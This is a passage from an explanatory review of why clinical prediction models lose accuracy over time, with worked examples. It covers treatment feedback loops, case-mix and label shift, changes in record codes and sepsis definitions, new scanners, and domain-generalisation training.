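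Testing the models on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Cooper and colleagues had stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but patients with asthma are a plausible exception.

The data do not establish that intensive care was the reason, because none of the 46 features records a treatment or a stay in intensive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalled that the project's doctors had said patients with asthma were "probably" admitted at once, possibly to intensive care. He added that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor earlier.

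Other explanations are possible. The database covered only admitted patients, so if doctors admitted people with asthma with milder pneumonia than other patients, fewer of them would die regardless of treatment. The database also counted any unrecorded condition as absent. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of death within 28 days than those without asthma. Sepsis is a different disease from pneumonia, and the confidence interval is wide (3% to 56% lower), but the result suggests that admission to intensive care may not fully explain the lower death rate among patients with asthma.

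Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Experts can set the model's asthma term to zero or change it to a positive value. But if asthma raises the risk for patients treated at home, setting the term to zero still understates their danger, and experts can't determine the right positive value from the data. In Caruana's view, deleting asthma from the data before training wouldn't solve the problem either, because other features, such as wheezing, could take over part of the association.

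Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would predict them better with the rule. Doctors deciding who can go home need to know the risk a patient would face without hospital care, but no patient in the database had been treated at home.

### EuroSCORE and safer heart surgery

EuroSCORE, published in 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

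| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The average predicted death rate rose while the actual death rate fell. EuroSCORE's formula stayed the same, so the average prediction can have risen only because the patients changed. For example, they were older, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. The researchers who analysed the operations suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before.

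In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) attribute the overprediction to rapidly improving outcomes. That is the most likely main cause, but the averages can't separate better care from other changes. The mix of operations also changed, and surgeons may have picked patients who were healthier in ways EuroSCORE doesn't record.

An outdated score can make a hospital's results look better than they are. If a hospital with typical patients had a death rate of 5% at the end of the period, it would have appeared to do much better than the predicted 7.6%, even though its rate was nearly twice the average. A revised version, EuroSCORE II, did not appear until 2012.

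### A worked example: the same patients under two treatment habits

Suppose that patients with a certain set of features have a 30% risk of death without treatment, and that treatment halves the risk to 15%. If staff treat a share *p* of these patients, chosen without regard to how ill they are, the death rate in the records is:

observed risk = (1 − *p*) × 30% + *p* × 15%

When staff treat 20% of the patients, the observed risk is 24% + 3% = 27%. When they treat 90%, it is 3% + 13.5% = 16.5%.

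| | Staff treat 20% | Staff treat 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 30% |
| Risk with treatment | 15% | 15% |
| Observed risk | 27% | 16.5% |
| Prediction of the old model | 27% | 27% |
| Prediction of a model retrained on these records | 27% | 16.5% |

A model trained in the first period estimates the risk of death at 27%, so in the second period it predicts 270 deaths per 1,000 patients, but only 165 occur. Fewer patients die because a larger share of them get the treatment. The disease is as dangerous as before, and the treatment is as effective.

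Retraining restores calibration, and the new model's prediction of 16.5% is correct as long as staff keep treating 90% of these patients. But suppose the hospital starts treating only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. The retrained model puts all these patients below that threshold, so staff stop treating them and 300 in every 1,000 die instead of 165. The old model would have kept them above the threshold because it predicted 27%, which overestimated deaths under current care but was close to the 30% risk without treatment.

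If the hospital retrains the model after the extra deaths, it learns a risk of 30% and staff treat everyone. The death rate falls to 15%, and the next retraining makes treatment look unnecessary again. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that high-risk patients appear to be low-risk because the prediction reflects the treatment that similar patients received, and that updating a successful model makes the problem worse.

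Uneven treatment can also reverse the ranking of patients by risk, as may have happened with asthma. Suppose a second group has an untreated risk of only 20%, staff treat 20% of its patients, and treatment again halves the risk. The group's observed risk is 18%, which is higher than the 16.5% in the first group when staff treat 90% of its patients. A model trained on these records would rank the second group as higher risk, although the first group would be at higher risk without treatment.

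### When the model itself changes treatment

In the worked example, treatment could change because of a new guideline or because of the model's own alerts. In 2019 Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that prognostic models would become victims of their own success unless developers accounted for the models' effect on treatment. Sperrin and colleagues were replying to this article.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never falls. The record then shows a high predicted risk and no event, as it would if the model had been wrong, so more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

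Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model on such records. They used data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In their first experiment, they split the Boston data into ten consecutive periods and trained a model to predict death. They assumed that staff acted on a certain share of the model's correct warnings and saved those patients. They changed the recorded outcomes to match and retrained the model after each period.

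Even when staff prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With sensitivity set at 90%, specificity (the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm) fell from 44% to 27%, so false alarms per 1,000 survivors would rise from 560 to 730. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

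The assumed benefit may not explain the whole loss. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect because a low score had reassured staff. In a unit where one patient in ten dies, that would add about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the alerts prevent at the 5% setting. These extra deaths occur among patients who look healthy, so a model has to raise many more false alarms to catch them.

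In the second experiment, using one model damaged the training data for another. The first model predicted acute kidney injury, which often precedes death, and the researchers built a new model to predict death. When staff prevented kidney injury in 5% of the correctly predicted cases, 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data disappeared, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. When they prevented it in 50% of those cases, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity fell to 54%. The AUROC changed little, falling at most from 0.86 to 0.83.

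*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in the first experiment and by 8% to 15% in the second. These are relative losses, so the fall from 44% to 27% is a loss of 39%. In a third experiment, two models used at the same time lowered each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This result depends partly on the simulation's rule that a prediction counted as invalid once staff had acted on the other model and changed the patient's condition.

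*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulation study, assumed the opposite reaction from staff. In its scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model is trained on that record. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays, changing a survivor's outcome to death whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctor trusted it.

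When doctors trusted the model completely, the false positive rate rose with each update from its initial 20%, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to hold it there, while the AUROC stayed stable. In another experiment, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year with these altered outcomes, but worse than one updated every year with the true outcomes. Retraining on only the most recent year, which had been the best strategy in earlier work without feedback, was one of the worst. The damage was considerably smaller when doctors were more sceptical of the model.

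The two simulations produce opposite errors because they make different assumptions about how staff respond to a warning. Vaid and colleagues assume that staff treat the patient more, so the retrained model predicts too little risk, while Adam and colleagues assume that staff give up, so it predicts too much. A hospital therefore can't tell which error its own model will make without knowing what its staff do when they see a high score.

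Neither study measured feedback in a working hospital, and two papers from 2026 do not fill that gap. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation of 130,000 admissions as its evidence that intervention erodes accuracy. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems over time and notes that predictions may alter the outcomes used to reassess a model, but it did not model this effect. The mechanism is well established because it follows from simple arithmetic, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

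### How a harmful model can look more accurate

A high AUROC after deployment does not prove that a model is helping patients. Suppose that under a hospital's usual treatment, 100 patients have a 60% risk of death and another 100 have a 30% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. The hospital can respond to the high scores by withdrawing treatment from the first group, which raises their risk to 80%, or by treating them more intensively, which lowers it to 40%.

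| | Deaths among 200 patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment for everyone | 90 | 0.65 |
| Treatment withdrawn from the high-risk group | 110 | 0.75 |
| More intensive treatment for the high-risk group | 70 | 0.55 |

Withdrawing treatment kills 20 more patients but raises the AUROC, because it widens the difference between the groups. More intensive treatment saves 20 patients but makes the model look little better than chance. Checking calibration can reveal the harm only until the model is retrained. After treatment is withdrawn, the model predicts a 60% risk for patients whose risk is now 80%, but retraining removes that discrepancy and leaves the harmful policy in place.

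Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this might happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of similar decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital can't learn this from its records because none of them received it.

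### Three proposed remedies

Sperrin and colleagues propose that a model used to guide treatment should estimate a patient's risk without treatment and under each available treatment. In the worked example, the model would report 30% without treatment and 15% with it. Both numbers stay correct when the share of treated patients changes, and a doctor needs to know the difference between them. They would still become outdated if the treatment improved, as heart surgery did.

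The two risks are hard to estimate from ordinary records. When staff treat 90% of 1,000 patients, the records contain 100 untreated patients, of whom 30 die. That 30% is the right estimate of the risk without treatment only if the untreated patients were otherwise like the treated ones. If doctors withheld treatment from the frailest patients, more than 30 would die and the treatment would look better than it is. Statistical methods can correct for frailty only if the records include it. The records must also include some untreated patients of each kind. The pneumonia database met neither condition for care at home. Randomised trials of the treatment avoid the problem of differences between treated and untreated patients, but few are large or detailed enough to give a separate estimate for every kind of patient.

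Most remedies for feedback depend on a record of the model's advice and what staff did, according to researchers' advice reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Without that record, a hospital can't tell a false alarm from a death that staff prevented. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a model may be working if staff usually follow its advice and its accuracy then seems to fall.

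A record of what staff did doesn't show what they would have done without the alert. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, lets nurses reply that treatment is already under way, which helps. But a nurse who replies that she will call a doctor might have called one anyway. Vaid and colleagues also tested two ways of using such records when retraining a model. One added a feature marking patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and the other left those patients out. Neither fully restored performance. In the first experiment, neither recovered the lost specificity, and in the second, neither made a noticeable difference when staff prevented a large share of the predicted events. Leaving patients out also removes the high-risk patients the model most needs to learn about.

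**A hospital can withhold the alerts from a random group of patients.** Those patients show what happens under usual care, so the hospital can measure the benefit of the alerts directly and retrain the model on outcomes that the model did not influence. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a version of this for pneumonia, randomising which clinicians had access to the model's predictions while leaving every decision to the doctor. They thought it unethical to randomise patients to hospital or home, because some severely ill people would be sent home.

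Withholding alerts from a comparison group raises an ethical problem, because those patients lose whatever benefit the alerts bring. If alerts were the reason treatment rose from 20% to 90% in the worked example, 27 in every 100 patients without alerts would die, compared with 16 or 17 in every 100 with them. Withholding alerts is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help, but becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit accumulates. This is a problem for long-term monitoring, which needs a comparison group for as long as the model is in use.

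Randomisation also has practical problems. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would stop trusting a system that randomly gave different advice for similar patients. Doctors may also apply what they learn from alerts to patients without them. Randomising whole hospital units, as the trial of the CONCERN warning system did, reduces both problems but requires many units. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, during which care may change enough to make the model outdated. Patients in the comparison group also still receive current usual care, so their outcomes don't show the risk without treatment, and a model retrained on them could still repeat the asthma error.

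## What happens when the patients, the measurements or the disease definitions change?

A prediction model can get worse even if staff test and treat patients exactly as before. The hospital may admit different patients, a new computer system may store the same measurements differently, or an expert panel may redefine the disease. Some of these changes make the model's predictions wrong, while others change only its performance figures and leave the predictions as good as before.

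### Why AUROC can fall while every predicted risk stays correct

A model's AUROC depends partly on the patients, because patients who differ greatly in risk are easier to rank. In the two invented hospitals below, the same model gives every patient the correct risk.

| Predicted and true risk | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 patients | 100 patients |
| 20% | 200 patients | 800 patients |
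| 50% | 400 patients | 100 patients |
| Patients with the outcome | 260 | 215 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Most patients in the second hospital have the same 20% risk, so no model with the same features can rank them. The model is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC might have the model retrained, which would not improve its predictions.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives a general proof that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only the mix of patients changes, provided that the training data included every kind of patient in the new population. It also proves that under label shift, the AUROC stays the same and calibration gets worse.

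According to the paper, the first pattern should occur mainly in prognosis, where a model predicts an effect from its causes (a future heart attack from age and cholesterol), and the second mainly in diagnosis, where a model infers a cause from its effects (pneumonia from a high temperature). The AUROC should therefore vary more between settings for prognostic models. In 1,170 later tests of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those tests concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures. The rule is also rough because many diagnostic models mix causes such as age with effects such as symptoms.

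Dutta and colleagues found that, within one health system, the Epic sepsis model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to intensive-care patients all being at high risk. This is plausible, but the model may also estimate individual risks less well there. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

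A steady AUROC can be just as misleading. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.92. When the new patients were more like one another, the AUROC fell to 0.88 although the model's weights were still right. When the new patients were more varied but the feature's effect on the outcome was a third weaker, the AUROC stayed at 0.92 although the model's predicted risks were wrong. The AUROC would have risen to 0.96 if those risks had been right.

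The researchers calculate that last figure by taking the model's predicted risks for the new patients, simulating outcomes from those risks, and measuring the AUROC against the simulated outcomes. They applied the method to a model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that produced it. In one later study the AUROC was 0.68 and the expected value was 0.69, so the change in patients explains about two thirds of the fall. In another the AUROC was 0.72, higher than in the trial but below the 0.77 expected for those patients.

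### Patients whom the training data hardly covered

Calibration is guaranteed to stay stable only if the model was already right about every kind of patient. Flexible models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are often wrong about rare kinds of patient.

If 10,000 training records include only ten patients over 90, whose true risk of death is 16%, there is about a one in six chance that none of the ten died. In that case, a model flexible enough to fit them separately could give everyone over 90 a risk near zero. While patients over 90 remain this rare, the model misses only one or two deaths in 10,000 patients. If the hospital takes over a geriatric service and 2,000 of every 10,000 patients are over 90, it misses about 320. Age has the same effect on survival as before, so this is pure covariate shift, yet the model is now badly calibrated.

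When a patient is unlike any in the training data, the prediction depends on the type of model. A decision tree gives people older than anyone in the training data the same risk as its oldest group. Logistic regression continues the trend from younger patients, which may or may not hold. A neural network's output depends on details of its training that have not been checked against data from such patients. One response is COMPOSER's filter, which marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate".

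### Correcting the risks when a disease becomes rarer

Under label shift, one formula corrects every prediction:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of a disease that affected 10% of patients in the training data but now affects only 5%.

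- The predicted odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The prevalence odds were 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9 and are now 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19.
- The corrected odds are 0.25 × (1/19) ÷ (1/9) = 0.118.
- The corrected risk is 0.118 / 1.118 = 10.6%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The original prediction implies that this patient's findings are 2.25 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, because they raise the odds of disease from 1/9 to 1/4. Under label shift that ratio stays the same, so the new odds are 1/19 × 2.25. Halving the predicted risk would give nearly the same answer here, but it would give far too low a figure for high risks. It would change an 80% prediction to 40%, whereas the formula gives 65%.

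The correction is invalid if the characteristics of patients with the disease have changed. For example, a clinic may see more cases because family doctors now refer people earlier, when their symptoms are milder. This common problem is called the spectrum effect. Van Amsterdam cites reviews in which the accuracy of diagnostic tests varied with how common the disease was.

The correction also makes predictions worse when the model's features already account for the change. In the table of two hospitals, the outcome is rarer in the second (21.5% against 26%) only because the patients are different, and every prediction is already correct. Applying the formula there would change a correct 50% risk to 44%. The formula also fails when a better treatment has lowered the death rate by helping some patients more than others, or when recorded cases have risen only because of more testing.

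### A new code for heart rate

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Staff still measured heart rate, but the code it was stored under changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how the switch affected prediction models. The hospital's records form MIMIC-III, a research database that many developers use, but the public version hides the year of each admission to protect privacy. The researchers got permission to see the years, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

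The study used 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Each model used 181 laboratory and vital-sign codes recorded in the first 24 hours, plus the patient's gender and race, to predict death in intensive care. The results below are for models retrained every year on data from all earlier years. The falls are the largest drops in AUROC from its value in 2003, the first test year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
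|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, accuracy dropped sharply at the switch. The models had learned to use code 211, which was now empty for every patient, and had no past data on code 220045. Software filled the gaps automatically, so the models still produced a risk estimate for every patient. Most did not recover quickly even with yearly retraining, presumably because records from the old system made up most of the training data. The exception was GRU-D, a network designed to handle missing values, which began to recover after about two years of new data.

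The remedy was to sort the 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, convert the values to common units and average them. Heart rate then became one feature, whichever system had recorded it, and three ways of measuring glucose became another. This cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06, and its fall on a second task, predicting a stay of more than three days, from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods did less well. Software that grouped codes by their written descriptions helped only some of the models, and a statistical method for compressing the raw codes did worse than using them unchanged.

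The usual test, which mixes patients from all years at random, would have hidden most of the problem. In that test, Nestor and colleagues' random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 on patients from later years. The study covers one hospital where almost all the codes were replaced, so a loss of 0.29 is probably close to the worst case. The loss was also preventable, because the records still held the same information under different codes.

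### A sepsis model over a decade

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) is the technical report of an investigation that used data from the same hospital, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the health news outlet STAT. The commercial sepsis models of Epic and another company, Dascena, were not publicly available, so the team built its own from the features the companies had published. It trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them, without updating them, on patients up to 2019. Each model used 24 hours of data to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

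| AUROC of each model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's features, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's features, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's features, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

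By the last period, the neural network with Epic's features was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.525. One cause, which the team confirmed by experiment, was the hospital's move in October 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. A model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. When the researchers removed nine coded diagnoses, such as diabetes and heart failure, and retrained the network, its AUROC in the last period rose to 0.671. Even with patients from all years mixed at random, including the codes raised the network's AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

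The codes don't explain everything, because logistic regression lost 0.08 whether or not it used them. A second suspected cause is how the study dated its outcome, the onset of sepsis, which depended partly on when staff took samples to look for infection. Over the years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and practices. These trends coincide with the loss, but the team did not measure how much of it they caused.

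Dascena's features, six vital signs and age, held up best. Yang, Karstens and colleagues caution that their results do not directly show how either company's product performs, and that they did not account for hospitals retraining their models.

### New scanners and old thresholds

New equipment can shift all of a model's scores up or down without changing how it ranks patients, so that a fixed threshold produces too many alerts or too few. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a Google system run at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024. The system uses mammograms to identify women who should return for further tests, but its results did not affect care in this study.

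The researchers had set the thresholds on scans from about 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the old scans. A stricter threshold lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

Newer scanners were probably part of the reason. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine made by Hologic, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic machine. But the mix of women and the habits of the human readers had also changed by 2023, so the study can't show how much the scanners contributed. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) describe a more specific cause, a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. After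 the upgrade, the recall rates of the system they tested roughly tripled, and each software version needed its own threshold. Such an upgrade may only sharpen the images. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated this sharpening and found that the balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted immediately.

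Changing a model's threshold is not always enough to correct for a different device. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. With a single threshold, the system flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. With a lower threshold just for the Philips machines, it still missed eight.

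A better scanner can also change what a diagnosis means. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which a more sensitive test moves patients from one stage of cancer to another although their health is the same. Suppose 16 of 100 patients with early-stage cancer die, and 70 of 100 with late-stage cancer. A new scanner finds hidden spread in 20 of the early-stage patients, eight of whom will die, and doctors reclassify all 20 as late-stage. The death rate becomes 10% in the early stage (8 of 80) and 65% in the late stage (78 of 120). Both rates have fallen, but the same 86 people die. A frozen model that uses stage as its only feature would apply the old death rates to the new groups and predict 97 deaths.

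### When the definition of sepsis changes

Before 2016, researchers usually used the Sepsis-2 definition, which required a suspected infection and at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Its replacement, Sepsis-3, requires an infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score that measures the failure of six organ systems. A patient with a chest infection, a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organs has sepsis only under Sepsis-2, while an elderly patient with an infection and failing kidneys but no fever may have it only under Sepsis-3.

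A model trained on the old definition will keep giving the first patient a high risk. Suppose it raises 100 alerts, 40 of them for patients with sepsis under Sepsis-2. If 15 of those 40 have no organ failure, and none of the other 60 patients meets the new definition, the positive predictive value drops from 40% to 25% when the hospital adopts Sepsis-3, even though the patients and their scores haven't changed.

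Dutta and colleagues measured this effect when they compared three current definitions using visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals between March and August 2024. They had trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 earlier local visits, using Sepsis-3 as the outcome. The model scored every patient every 15 minutes, but staff could not see the scores, so the scores could not affect care.

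| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Based on the SEP-1 rule | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The last column uses thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. If a hospital switched from Sepsis-3 to the Adult Sepsis Event, an unchanged model's AUROC would fall by 0.04 and its positive predictive value would roughly halve. Switching to the SEP-1 definition instead would raise the AUROC but still lower the positive predictive value.

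The definitions differ on who has sepsis and when it begins. The evaluation used only scores from before onset, and the AUROC in the table is higher for definitions with a longer time between arrival and onset. A later onset probably gives the scores more time to rise, though three definitions are too few to establish this.

Even under a single definition, the choice of onset time can affect a model's measured performance. Sepsis-3 does not specify when onset occurs, so researchers use the rise in the SOFA score, the first suspicion of infection, or whichever comes first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, used MIMIC-III data to train three types of model on each version. The worst model under the "suspicion" version had an AUROC of 0.844, higher than the 0.829 of the best model under the "whichever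 comes first" version. Anyone comparing two published models that used different versions could therefore pick the worse one.

Much of that gap came from differences in which patients were included. The study excluded people whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, so each version of the onset excluded different people. When Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest exclusions to all three versions, the range of the best model's AUROC narrowed from 0.829–0.869 to 0.829–0.851.

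Differences in how sepsis was defined may also explain part of the poor reputation of Epic's first sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues list outside tests in which its AUROC was 0.83 when diagnosis codes defined sepsis, 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1. The model did best in the test whose definition was closest to the billing records. The hospitals and patients also differed, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

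A new disease definition can still make a model less useful. If a hospital adopts Sepsis-3 because it wants to treat organ failure early, alerts about feverish patients with healthy organs waste staff time, even when they are correct under the old definition. The hospital would need to retrain the model on the new outcome.

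## How much accuracy do models lose over the years, and does a different way of training prevent it?

Most models that researchers have followed for several years kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. Large losses of AUROC happen, but many of the documented ones come from a single Boston hospital. Some newer training methods slow the loss, but each relies on an assumption about what will stay the same over time.

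### Calibration worsens more often than ranking

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, screened 4,457 publications and found only 15 in which researchers had tried to protect a clinical model against change over time. Most of these studies covered intensive-care, surgical or other hospital patients, and 13 used logistic regression. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination got worse in only three of 12. All three used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a new record system changed the code for heart rate. The other nine each used data from several centres.

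The review probably overstates how often calibration fails, because it left out studies that didn't try a remedy, and researchers are more likely to try one where they have seen a problem. The studies also had no common threshold for deterioration.

A simple equation helps to describe what goes wrong. The log odds of a risk *p* are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). After a model has been in use for a while, one can fit this line to the new patients:

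log odds of the observed outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the predictions are right on average at every level of risk. In level drift, *a* moves away from zero while *b* stays near 1. Every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor, and adding one constant to the log-odds corrects them all. In structural drift, the model's weights are no longer right, and *b* often moves away from 1 too. If *b* falls to 0.5 and *a* stays at 0, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a true risk of 67%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 33%. Rescaling all the predictions can bring *b* back to 1, but it can't correct errors that the wrong weights cause in how the model ranks patients.

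The drift found in the review looks mostly like level drift. Eight of the 15 studies linked it to how common the outcome was, and only two linked it to a change in the association between features and outcome. Guo and colleagues also found that every kind of correction, even the simplest, generally restored calibration but often left discrimination unchanged.

### Twelve years of intensive care in Boston

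The same group then measured the loss of accuracy over time in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), using records of about 39,000 patients who were in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, the networks predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

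The losses were larger for sepsis and long stays than for death and ventilation. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. The researchers translated this drop into results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, when the model triggers an alert at a predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
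| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 2017–2019 records without outcomes | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Without updates, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its original test. Training on all data up to 2016 helped, but for some outcomes, a model trained on patients from 2017–2019 had an AUROC up to 0.071 higher still. No hospital could have had that model in 2017, so it serves only as a benchmark for the best achievable result.

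A loss of 0.09 is less than half the fall from 0.73 to 0.53 that Yang, Karstens and colleagues found in the same hospital's records. The two studies used different features and predicted sepsis over different periods. The loss measured for one model on one task is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy other models in the same hospital will lose.

### Training a model to use what stays the same

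Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all past patients and ignores when they were treated. Domain generalisation makes use of the dates. It treats each period as a separate environment and rewards the model for relying on patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that they will also hold in a period the model has never seen. Many of the methods minimise something like this:

average loss + λ × difference between periods

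The number λ sets how much the difference counts, and methods differ in how they measure it. A neural network turns each patient's features into an internal summary, a list of numbers from which it calculates the risk. One method compares the averages and correlations of those numbers between periods. Another trains a second network to predict the period from the summary, and trains the first to produce summaries that make this prediction fail. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a summary from which the same final formula works best in every period. Group distributionally robust optimisation drops the penalty and instead concentrates training on whichever period the model currently predicts worst.

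Unsupervised domain adaptation adds records from the new period without their outcomes. A hospital can get these records early because it has patients' features before it knows their outcomes. The penalty then applies to differences between old and new patients.

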